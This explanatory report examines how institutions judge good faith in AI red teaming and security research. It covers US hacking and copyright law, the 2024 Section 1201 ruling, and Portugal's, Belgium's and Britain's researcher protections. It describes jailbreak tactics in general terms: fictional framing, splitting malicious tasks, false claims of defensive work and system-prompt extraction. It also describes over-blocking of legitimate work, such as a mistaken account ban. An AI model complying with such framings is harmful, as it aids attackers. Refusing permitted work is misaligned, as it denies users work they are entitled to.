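# How institutions decide whether people probing powerful AI act in good faith

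## What a good-faith test is and why AI testing needs one

A good-faith test is a rule an institution uses to decide whether someone probing a system deserves protection or access. Prosecutors already apply such rules to hackers who report the security flaws they find, and courts apply versions of them to journalists and whistleblowers. AI companies now need them too, because people who look for dangerous flaws in AI systems often do the same things an attacker would.

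Two people send a chatbot the same forbidden request. Both ask for working code to break into a common make of office router, and both present the request as a scene in a novel so that the model won't refuse. The model answers both, and their actions differ only after that. One is a researcher, who saves the exchange, repeats the trick to make sure it wasn't luck, and writes to the chatbot's developer the next morning. The other is a thief, who runs the code against a dentist's office that night.

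### What the company's logs show

For both conversations, the company that runs the chatbot has a record of the text, the account, a payment card and a rough location. But the two people differ mostly in what they did next, outside the chatbot, and the company has no record of the email the researcher was about to write or of the dentist's network.

Reading the text more closely is of limited help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react when a model's safeguards get in their way, paired single queries with both a harmless and a harmful reason for asking. Its labelling guide has a separate category, "ambiguous", for requests that, like the router request, could reasonably be read as harmless or harmful depending on context.

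Real traffic is just as mixed. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 450 prompts about security and privacy from a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 10.2% of them, users were probing the model's own security abilities and limits, and in 6.9% they wanted help with attacks. These shares don't represent all traffic, because the team sampled 50 prompts from each of nine topics after dropping conversations flagged as toxic and prompts with known jailbreaking openings. When two security researchers on the team independently labelled 1,325 prompts, they at first agreed only 83% of the time on whether a prompt concerned security at all, and motive is much harder to judge from text than topic is.

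If the company asks people why they want to know, they can easily lie. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that attackers in an espionage campaign it uncovered in 2025 told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. An honest tester would say much the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that overt bad intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since capable ones hide it. A filter that looks for stated bad intent will therefore mainly catch unsophisticated actors.

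Account details can mislead as well. The same investigators found attackers who stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software reach a model, and used them to run their operations, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. One campaign against European political parties ran this way for a month. Sometimes there is no text to read, as when a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service sent its traffic through an arrangement under which nobody retains the data.

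Logs are still useful. Anthropic says that exchanges which look harmless one at a time can give clear warning signs when analysed together and in context. In one case, its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. Staff then looked further, partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. Context helped, but it took an investigation, and part of what mattered was which institution was behind the request.

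### Jailbreaks, red teams and disclosure

The trick with the novel is a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model produce what its safeguards should stop. A jailbreak doesn't have to involve clever wording. The spies in the 2025 case also split their operation into small, innocent-looking tasks so that Claude never had the full context.

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would in order to find its flaws. In computer security, a red team has the owner's authorization. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that people in AI use the term more loosely, to mean looking for a broader set of flaws, and that outsiders may do this without the company's explicit consent. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse"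 and doesn't mention permission. Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of permission, because a volunteer has no contract to point to, as a hired red team does, and has to show good faith some other way.

One common way is coordinated disclosure: reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing only after an agreed time or a fix. The agreed time is usually 90 days. Security researchers have long practice in this, but when Longpre and colleagues compared notes with others who test AI, they found little agreement on whether to warn a company before publishing, or whether to print the offending prompts at all. (These were informal conversations among people already doing the work, so anyone whom the uncertainty had scared off was missing.)

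A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people from being punished, sued or denied access if they meet stated conditions. The good-faith test is usually the main condition.

AI testers depend on such promises more than most researchers do, because a leading chatbot usually requires an account and only the user and the company can see its answers. The company can therefore decide who gets to test it, whereas anyone can use a search engine without an account or read a public post on a social network. As of early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

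### Motive, conduct and status

Good-faith tests come in three kinds. A motive test concerns why the person acted. Anthropic, for example, requires outsiders who test its computer systems to do so "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A conduct test concerns what the person did, such as how much data they took and whom they told. Anthropic's policy also permits only actions "minimally required" to prove that the vulnerability exists. Security researchers call this harm minimization, which includes avoiding damage to systems, data or people. A status test concerns who the person is. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, vets applicants before admitting them to its network of outside red teamers.

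Most real rules consider both motive and conduct. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, has written an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that AI companies can adopt. To qualify, a person must use the AI system for the purpose of good-faith testing, test in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer. The statement puts purpose first, but anyone applying it will in practice infer motive from conduct, because nearly all of HackerOne's examples of what may not qualify are acts that leave a trace. These examples include withholding findings unless someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor.

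Status is weak evidence of what a person will do, though it is the easiest of the three to check early on. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One, who had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another, looked on paper like a promising young security researcher. The group looked for unknown flaws in security products and tested its exploits on lab copies, as a legitimate researcher would. But it also broke into an education company and took students' personal data in bulk.

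Credentials can also mislead in the other direction. The people behind the biology cases in the same investigation were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It banned their accounts anyway, because they had got round its regional blocks and taken steps to hide what their research was for, and because the knowledge was dangerous whoever held it. A good-faith test cannot settle that last problem, since some answers may be too risky to give even to an honest person.

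### Before or after, and who judges

An institution can apply its test before the probing or afterwards. If it judges beforehand, the researcher knows where they stand, but the institution has to predict behavior and will rely on status because there is no conduct to judge yet. If it judges afterwards, it can look at whether the person reported the flaw, whom they told and what they kept, but by then the researcher has taken the risk. Longpre and colleagues wanted both. Universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers in advance, and someone independent would hear appeals from those whose accounts a company had closed. The legal half of their proposal works only afterwards, because protection depends on whether the person kept to the rules. HackerOne allows for something in between by telling researchers to ask first if they think a plan might fall outside the definition.

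The judge may be the company itself, a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges, a court, or a regulator. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators approve the researchers who may receive a large platform's non-public data. In AI, companies do much of the judging, and they have an interest in the result because the researcher has brought evidence that their product is flawed. In early 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. They may have judged fairly, but a researcher they ruled against had nobody else to appeal to.

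### What protection can mean

Passing a test can bring very different things, and different institutions hand them out.

| Protection | Who can give it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No prosecution | Prosecutors, by policy; legislators, by statute | The company may still sue or close the account |
| No civil suit | The company, by promise; legislators, by statute | Prosecutors and other companies may still act |
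| No account suspension | The company | Legal action of every kind |
| No forced disclosure of sources | Courts, often under shield laws for journalists | The journalist may still face a suit over the story |
| No dismissal | Legislators, through whistleblower laws that courts and tribunals apply | Outside testers usually have no job to protect |
| Access to more | The company or a regulator | Whoever gave the access may withdraw it |

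A person can easily have one of these and lack the rest. Suppose a researcher tests a customer-service chatbot whose owner has adopted HackerOne's terms. The owner has promised not to sue or report the researcher and has waived the parts of its terms of service that would have restricted the test. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company has promised nothing, and HackerOne says its terms don't bind third parties. They don't bind prosecutors either. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Some requests, particularly for certain kinds of images, may be crimes whatever the reason for making them.

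Even researchers with full access can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The company had trusted them with far more access than any outside tester gets. The three accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, and OpenAI denies that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

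### The two errors

A good-faith test can fail in two ways. False acceptance means protecting an impostor, and false refusal means turning away an honest researcher.

A false refusal made news in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as log4j for "cyber abuse" after the researcher used its coding tool, Codex, to reverse engineer a Samsung television (to work out how its software operates). Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, quotes an OpenAI engineer who called such blocks "mostly accidental", blamed "difficult decision boundaries", and said the company had no rule against reverse engineering. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), reported that the researcher owned the television and lost about $500 of credit with the account, and that OpenAI apologised and restored everything after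 11 days. The researcher lost access to the tool even though nobody had sued or prosecuted them and, by the engineer's account, they had broken no rule.

Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, this is a case of false acceptance, because both companies paid the person as a helpful researcher while that person was extorting them.

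False refusals are likely to be the more common error because honest people probably far outnumber attackers. In an invented example, 10,000 people send a model suspicious-looking security requests, 100 of them mean harm, and a test judges 95% of each group correctly. The test stops 95 attackers but also refuses 495 of the 9,900 honest people, so about five in six of the people it refuses are honest. Whenever attackers are rare, even a good test will refuse many honest people for each attacker it stops. A stricter test catches a few more attackers but refuses even more honest people for each one. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence about each person.

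The two errors harm different people. A false acceptance first harms the victims, such as the dentist in the opening example or the customers whose data the extortionist took, and then the company, which gets blamed. A false refusal immediately harms the researcher, who loses access or faces legal fees, and later harms the users of a system whose flaw nobody reported. Hardly anyone traces that later harm back to the refusal, so a company has good reason to be too strict.

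Strictness can also harm safety. Longpre and colleagues warn that honest testers will stop investigating weaknesses that attackers continue to exploit. Koebler found hobbyists leaving the big companies' models for ones they can run on their own machines, where no company can turn them away or see what they are doing.

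## US hacking and copyright law: the 2022 charging policy and the AI researchers' failed petition

The main hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to get information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. The basic offense doesn't require malice, so someone who breaks into a hospital's server to warn the hospital violates the same rule as someone who does it to steal patient files. The Act carries civil as well as criminal penalties, as the law firm Kaufman & Canoles notes in *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, so a company can sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

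### What Van Buren changed

For years courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed one's access. On a broad reading, an employee who broke the office computer policy, or a user who ignored a website's terms of service, had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court chose a narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to see the record and his reason for looking made no difference. Under the ruling, a person exceeds their access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put an area off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed.

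The ruling helps testers who have a valid account but break its terms. It doesn't help people who have no permission to be on the machine at all, as is often the case for volunteers who find a security flaw in a company's server. A good motive doesn't protect them, because the ruling didn't make liability depend on motive, and Van Buren won even though his was bad.

### The definition, clause by clause

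In May 2022 the Justice Department made motive a factor in charging decisions again by announcing, for the first time as a matter of policy, that its lawyers should not prosecute good-faith security research. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, described this as putting a longstanding informal position into writing. The full text is in the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the manual that federal prosecutors follow. The department took its definition of good-faith security research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. HackerOne later based its terms for AI testers on the same wording.

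| Clause | Kind of test | Evidence a prosecutor might use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: access "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Motive | Messages, notes, demands for money |
| Harm: activity carried out "in a manner designed to avoid any harm" | Conduct | How much data the person copied, whether they used test accounts, what they switched off |
| Use: findings "used primarily to promote the security or safety" of such systems or their users | Mostly conduct | Whom the person told and when, whether they sold anything |

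"Solely" is the strictest word in the definition. Read literally, it excludes anyone who also hopes for a fee, a conference talk or the satisfaction of embarrassing a company that ignored earlier warnings, and few researchers have no such motives. The department did not say which other motives are acceptable. Its one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner, which suggests that prosecutors have more blatant cases in mind than a researcher who also wants credit.

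Under the purpose clause, the testing must also concern a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that leaks its users' messages has one, but it's much less clear whether a chatbot that turns down job applicants with foreign names does. Much AI safety testing looks for faults closer to the second kind.

The harm clause concerns how the person set up the test. As worded, it could cover a tester who took sensible precautions but still crashed a server, and it would exclude a reckless tester who happened to break nothing. The use clause concerns what happens to the findings afterwards. Because the word is "primarily" rather than "solely", a researcher can publish a paper or collect a reward as long as the findings mainly go towards making such systems safer, but selling the flaw to a spyware maker would not qualify.

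According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), to qualify, the defendant's conduct must have consisted of good-faith research, and the defendant must have intended it to. The available evidence must also show both, which favors people who keep dated notes and report quickly. The definition does not depend on status, so a teenager can qualify as easily as a professor.

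### The Uber payment

An older case shows how much the result of such a test depends on who applies it. In November 2016 two men emailed Uber, the ride-hailing company, to say they had its data. They wanted at least $100,000. They had used stolen passwords to get into Uber's private code, found a key there to its cloud storage, and copied records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers.

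Uber paid them that amount in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, a reward scheme that HackerOne ran. The program normally paid at most $10,000. The men signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Ten days before their email, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company's security after an earlier breach. The commission learned of the new breach only a year later, when Uber's new chief executive made it public.

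The two hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected that argument in March 2025 because authorization has to exist when the access happens.

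The Justice Department's definition did not exist in 2016, but the hackers would probably have failed any of its clauses. The purpose clause is the hardest to apply. Bounty programs pay people, so asking for money proves little by itself, and the hackers could have insisted that they were only testing. The threat behind their request reveals their purpose, but extortionists can learn to phrase a threat politely. The use clause is easier to apply, since the hackers used what they found to get paid. The harm clause provides the clearest test, because a tester can prove that a storage key works by opening a handful of records and does not need 57 million. Server logs record that kind of access, whatever the person says about their intentions.

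Better wording would not have helped Uber, though, because its security staff knew how much the men had taken. They disguised an extortion payment as a reward because it was convenient to believe that a reward did not have to be reported as a breach. This was a false acceptance in which the people judging good faith wanted the impostors to pass, and it is a reason to be wary of any scheme in which a company alone decides who acted in good faith.

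### Where the policy stops

In May 2026 the prosecutors' manual still contained the May 2022 policy, with its text unchanged. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act. If they intend to bring charges against that section's written advice, they must first tell the Deputy Attorney General's office.

Under its final clause, the chapter gives nobody a right they can rely on in court, so a researcher who is prosecuted can't ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the prosecutor ignored the policy. The department can also rewrite the policy at any time without going to Congress.

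The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors. *Research Threats*, an archive of legal threats kept by the disclose.io project, includes the case of Josh Renaud, a newspaper reporter who found in 2021 that a Missouri state website was exposing teachers' personal information. It records that his newspaper held the story until the state could protect the data. The governor still accused Renaud of hacking, and a county prosecutor took four months to drop the matter. The policy doesn't cover civil suits either. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf, a researcher who had told a local television station what a ransomware gang had stolen from the city. It asked for damages and got a restraining order to stop him from talking about the data.

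For people who test AI models, the policy's section on terms of service may matter more than its definition. Prosecutors will not bring a case just because somebody broke the terms of a website open to the public, or used a false name on one. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account therefore seems unlikely to be charged with exceeding their access. But if the company expressly withdraws permission in a clear written order to stop, and the person receives and understands it, the department will treat that person as unauthorized from then on. It isn't settled whether an automated ban notice is clear enough to count.

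### How often researchers face legal threats

Most researchers are unlikely to be prosecuted, but they face a greater risk of receiving a letter from a company's lawyers. The best evidence on how companies respond to honest testers comes from an experiment by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. Four established researchers, two at universities and two independent, wrote to 75 consumer technology companies to ask for permission to test one product from each.

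Thirty-nine of the companies never answered. Fifteen said yes, five said no, and the other exchanges lapsed or stalled over a request for a phone call. Only two of the fifteen agreed without conditions, and four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published.

The team then excluded companies that might never have seen the request and those with which it had ended the exchange itself. Among the rest, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independents from 2 of 20. The gap looks like the result of an unwritten status test, though some of it may come from which companies each group wrote to. Of the academics' 33 companies, 15 had a published policy on vulnerability reports, against 3 of the independents' 20, and companies with such policies tended to say yes more often. During recruiting, three researchers who had been willing to take part pulled out, two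 of them because they feared retaliation from the companies.

The same team surveyed more than 100 vulnerability researchers, recruited through public mailing lists, and almost a quarter reported legal threats or legal action. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026, and 52% of the researchers had at some point received a legal threat. The higher share doesn't show that threats have doubled, because Doe and Whittaker recruited through their own newsletters and social media and expected people with a story to tell to be keener to answer.

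Their figures on what followed the threats are more useful. Of the respondents who had faced legal threats, 69% got a formal demand or letter and 8% reported a lawsuit. About 63% neither withdrew nor changed their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened, said that fear of threats from lawyers or criminals had affected what they did. In some cases an employer decided to retract the work because it did not want to risk a lawsuit.

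Fear may also affect whether researchers report flaws at all. Lawfare cites a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, in which 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure. That figure may overstate the effect, since people are often braver in practice than in a questionnaire.

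In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), however, people who earn bug bounties ranked legal threats second from last among the difficulties of the work. One interviewee said that such threats are rare, and another said that every program on HackerOne should already promise not to sue. These hunters mostly work where a company has invited them, so the ranking probably reflects the protection an invitation gives, and it can't show that uninvited testers are safe. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, also judge that the risks from hacking and copyright law have become better understood and in some respects considerably smaller, though real risks remain.

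The studies suggest that security researchers have a fair chance of receiving a threatening letter during their careers and a small chance of being sued. All of this research covers ordinary software. AI companies can simply close an unwelcome tester's account, and this mattered a great deal when AI researchers petitioned for help under copyright law.

### Section 1201 and the petition for AI research

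Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was worried about film and music piracy. But computer programs are copyrighted too, so a researcher who breaks a lock to inspect the software in a car or a thermostat may violate the law without pirating anything, and the copyright owner can sue. In an early case, a threat of legal action under this law led a group at Princeton to withdraw a paper that a conference had accepted.

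Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Register's advice, grants exemptions for people whose lawful work the ban is hurting. One of them covers good-faith security research and defines it in much the same words as the Justice Department's policy, but it also requires the tester either to have lawfully acquired the device or to have permission from whoever runs the system. The exemption works for someone taking apart their own thermostat, but it's little use to someone testing ChatGPT without the operator's permission, because ChatGPT runs on computers the tester doesn't own.

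In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to let researchers bypass the access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academics supported the idea but wanted it to cover AI "trustworthiness" research in general, including research on discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement by the models. They worried that the existing exemption protects only security research, so a researcher who got a model to discriminate might have no legal protection. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in to stress the value of such research.

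The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app makers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the exemption was far too broad, since manufacturers now put AI into disc players and televisions, and that it was too early to make rules for AI this way. They also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break. The opponents said that the obstacle for researchers was the terms of service, and that the Copyright Office can't release anyone from a contract.

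### Why the Register said no

The Register largely agreed with that last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research socially important and found that it was probably fair use, to the extent that it involved copying. She recommended against the exemption because section 1201 did not seem to be the obstacle to the research. The final rule, published in the Federal Register on October 28, 2024, adopted her recommendation.

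Section 1201 covers a lock only if, in its ordinary operation, it requires something such as a password or a decryption step before giving access to the work. The Register applied this test to three kinds of barrier.

A login page is a clear example of such a lock, and a researcher who hacked one could be liable. But the researchers had described only opening a new account after a ban, with another card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. Most district courts that have considered the question hold that entering valid credentials does not bypass the lock, even if the person had no right to use them.

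Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, but they don't require anything from the user before granting access. One workaround in the record was to wait longer between requests whenever the system returned an error, which OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do. Another was to switch between internet addresses. The Register thought the law probably didn't cover this either, although she had little evidence.

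Jailbreak prompts were the most important of the three for AI safety. Companies use filters, hidden instructions and extra training to keep a model from giving harmful answers. The Register reasoned that none of these works like a lock, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through without any key. A jailbreak prompt is also just more text, which the model processes like any other. It may defeat a safeguard's purpose without disabling the technology itself.

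She then looked for research that section 1201 had stopped and found none. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu kept suspending accounts, but the team never mentioned fear of copyright law. Midjourney had repeatedly banned a researcher who was studying whether its image generator copied film stills. He opened more accounts and finished the project, and nobody sued him under section 1201. The supporters had cited the safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues as evidence that the law was deterring people. The Register noted that the paper gave no example of a project that section 1201 had deterred, and that it hurt their case by stating that legal protection alone would not stop companies from closing accounts.

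The NTIA, whose views the Register must consider, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but still wanted to grant the exemption. It argued that some jailbreaks do bypass a digital lock. A researcher who tricks a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote, has gained access to text that the developer trained the model not to reveal. The NTIA also gave more weight than the Register did to academics who said that section 1201 worried them. The Register didn't think such statements were enough without at least one concrete case. That standard is hard to meet because people rarely leave a record of research they decided not to do.

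She also rejected the NTIA's fallback suggestion, which was to read "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption as covering at least some biased or infringing output. She replied that nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and that its requirement of ownership or permission would probably defeat the purpose anyway. The Justice Department's definition uses the same phrase, so its meaning for AI researchers remains uncertain there too.

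### Why this is not a safe harbor

Although the petition was denied, the researchers gained a federal office's published explanation of why the usual methods of AI testing probably don't breach section 1201. The Register gave this as a reason to refuse, because an exemption for good-faith researchers could have implied that everyone without one was breaking the law, when they probably weren't.

But the Register's reasoning doesn't depend on good faith. If a jailbreak prompt doesn't bypass a digital lock, that is true regardless of who writes it. She found only that section 1201 probably doesn't cover the conduct, so she set no conditions that would separate researchers from impostors. She also hedged, repeatedly writing that the conduct did not "appear" to fall under section 1201 on the record before her. A court could decide otherwise if it had a different record or agreed with the NTIA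 about system prompts.

Even if opening new accounts after a ban does not violate copyright law, other laws still apply. The Register added that she was not endorsing the practice. It may breach a contract, and if the company has sent a clear written order to stay away, it may also count as unauthorized access under the hacking law.

The Register had further doubts about exempting work on other people's servers. Running a large model costs money, and researchers who send it huge numbers of requests without permission add to the company's costs, which might lead it to cut back free or cheap access for everyone. Supporters of a future petition would need to address that concern and provide evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a researcher who dropped a project on a lawyer's advice about section 1201, or a company that threatened to sue under it.

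A new round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register announced on October 28, 2026 that she intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption and every other current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full process again. The office also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten proposed classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists six of them, one each on captioning, disc playback, smart TVs and repair, and two on video games. None of these is about AI research, though one of the other four could be. The first comments are due on December 7, 2026. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so if AI research isn't among the ten classes, its supporters will probably have to wait until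 2029 to ask again.

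## Portugal's checklist, and Britain's plan to protect only accredited researchers

Researchers can't rely on the 2022 US charging policy in court. Some European countries have gone further and written good faith into their criminal law. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide from the disclose.io project, lists four in the EU: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal. Britain has promised a similar law but hasn't passed one. Portugal protects anyone who meets a list of conditions, most of them about conduct. The British government's plan would protect about 300 people approved by a professional body, and only for a small part of what security researchers do.

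### Article 8-A, condition by condition

Portugal's Cybercrime Law makes it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025, added an exception, Article 8-A. The decree came into force on April 3, 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026), so judges have had little time to interpret it. The exception covers only unauthorized access and unlawful interception of data, so it would not protect someone accused of sabotage.

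A researcher must meet all the conditions. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) and *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* (Infosecurity Magazine) list most of them. *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (ThaiCERT, 2025) adds that researchers must not have created the flaw.

| Condition | Records that could settle it |
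|---|---|
| Act only to find flaws that the researcher did not create | Notes and messages, if there are any |
| Seek no gain beyond normal professional pay | Bank records, emails that mention money |
| Use proportionate methods, limited to the purpose | The system's logs of commands run and files opened |
| Cause no disruption, damage or needless copying | Outage reports, logs of data leaving the system |
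| Avoid the banned techniques | Traffic logs, deceptive emails, files left behind |
| Report the flaw immediately | The times of the intrusion and of the report |
| Keep the data confidential and delete it within 10 days of the fix | Very few, since any copy is on the researcher's own machine |

The banned techniques include denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware are also banned. An investigator can check for these techniques using evidence the researcher doesn't control, and can check proportionality, copying and the time of the report in the same way. Deletion is the weakest conduct condition, because researchers can't prove they kept no second copy.

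Purpose is harder to check. Before the proposal became law, Joana Bernardo, a lawyer at the Portuguese firm VdA, argued that it would let intruders escape punishment by claiming they had been looking for flaws to disclose responsibly, as long as they also acted proportionately and filed the required reports. Bernardo warned that this could encourage break-ins and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for damage.

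The objection would be a good one if the purpose condition stood alone, since any intruder can claim to meet it. But the intruder must also have reported the break-in straight away, and someone stealing customer records has little reason to tell the owner and the government the same day. The checklist would do worse against a person who promptly reports a flaw and also sells it, because the owner would receive an ordinary, helpful report and the sale would leave no trace in the owner's logs.

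The money condition could wrongly deny protection to testers acting in good faith. A salaried tester at a security company meets the condition, because the law allows normal professional pay. The position of a freelancer who lives on bug bounties is less clear. If the company being tested runs a bounty program, the freelancer has permission and hardly needs Article 8-A. If it doesn't, a freelancer who reports a flaw hoping for a reward might lose protection because of that hope, even if they demanded and took nothing.

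Portugal could have required ethical hackers to be certified or officially registered. While the proposal was before the legislature, ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* (July 2025) listed both among the open questions about who should count as an ethical hacker. None of the published summaries of the final law mentions either requirement, so a student can qualify on the same terms as a consultant.

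### How soon is "immediately"?

A researcher who wants to comply has to know whom to tell and by when, and neither is as clear as it should be. Woolslayer, policy counsel at HackerOne, lists the system's owner, the holder of any data involved and the national cybersecurity authority. Infosecurity Magazine lists the owner and the data protection regulator. Someone who read only one of these summaries could easily notify the wrong office.

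"Immediately" is also vague. A careful tester may want two days to rule out a false alarm, and a prosecutor could argue that two days is too long.

Belgium's cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024 sets fixed deadlines instead. A researcher must send a short notice within 24 hours of discovering a possible flaw and a full report within 72 hours. Both go to the organization responsible for the system and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. The researcher must have no intent to defraud or harm, may go only as far as necessary to verify that the flaw exists, and may not publish anything about it without the Centre's agreement.

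These deadlines are easy to apply because a court needs only two timestamps. The short first notice also lets a researcher report a suspected flaw before being sure of it. However, an intruder caught within the first day can claim that they planned to send the notice that evening. Portugal's wording weakens that excuse, but it also weakens the position of an honest tester who finds a flaw late at night and waits until morning to report it.

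Belgium's limit on publication is a bigger departure from normal practice. Under the usual 90-day convention, a researcher can publish even if the company has done nothing, which gives companies a reason to act. A Belgian researcher who wants the law's protection gives up that leverage unless the Centre allows publication. At least a public authority makes that decision rather than the company whose product is flawed. Portugal requires confidentiality while the process lasts, but it's unclear when the process ends if the owner never fixes the flaw.

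### Britain's law without a defense

Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, before companies had any routine way of receiving reports of security flaws from outsiders. It makes unauthorized access a crime and has no defense for people who meant well.

Daniel Cuthbert's 2005 conviction shows what that can lead to. Cuthbert had donated through a charity's website after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and when no confirmation page appeared, he ran two tests to see whether the site was a scam. They set off an intrusion alarm. Briefly's *UK finally vows to look at 35-year-old Computer Misuse Act* recounts that the judge found the case proved "with some considerable regret". This was a false refusal, but the judge seems to have believed Cuthbert, and better evidence of good faith wouldn't have helped. Cuthbert later became co-chair of a British government advisory board on cybersecurity, and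 was among those who publicized Portugal's change in the law, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*.

British researchers mostly rely on prosecutors' discretion, much as American ones do. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, one researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. In the same article, the industry responds that nobody can get professional insurance or instruct staff based on such a remark.

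In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, promised a statutory defense for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". Such a defense would let a court acquit somebody who had entered a system without permission, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the police from investigating them first.

### Who and what the British plan would cover

The safeguards turned out to be narrow. People briefed on the details described them to The Record in May 2026, shortly after the King's Speech (which sets out the government's planned laws) announced the reform. The government hadn't published the details, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, said it was still refining its proposal.

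The defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. A scan sends requests to a machine to learn what software it runs and whether that software has known flaws. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside Britain, so the plan would mostly legalize an existing practice.

Researchers would also have to stop the moment they found a flaw. This rule minimizes harm so strictly that it defeats the purpose of the test. A scan may show that a server runs an outdated program, but not whether the owner has already blocked the weakness another way. Owners routinely want proof before they act, and researchers couldn't provide it under this rule. Belgium's law, by contrast, lets researchers do what is necessary to verify the flaw.

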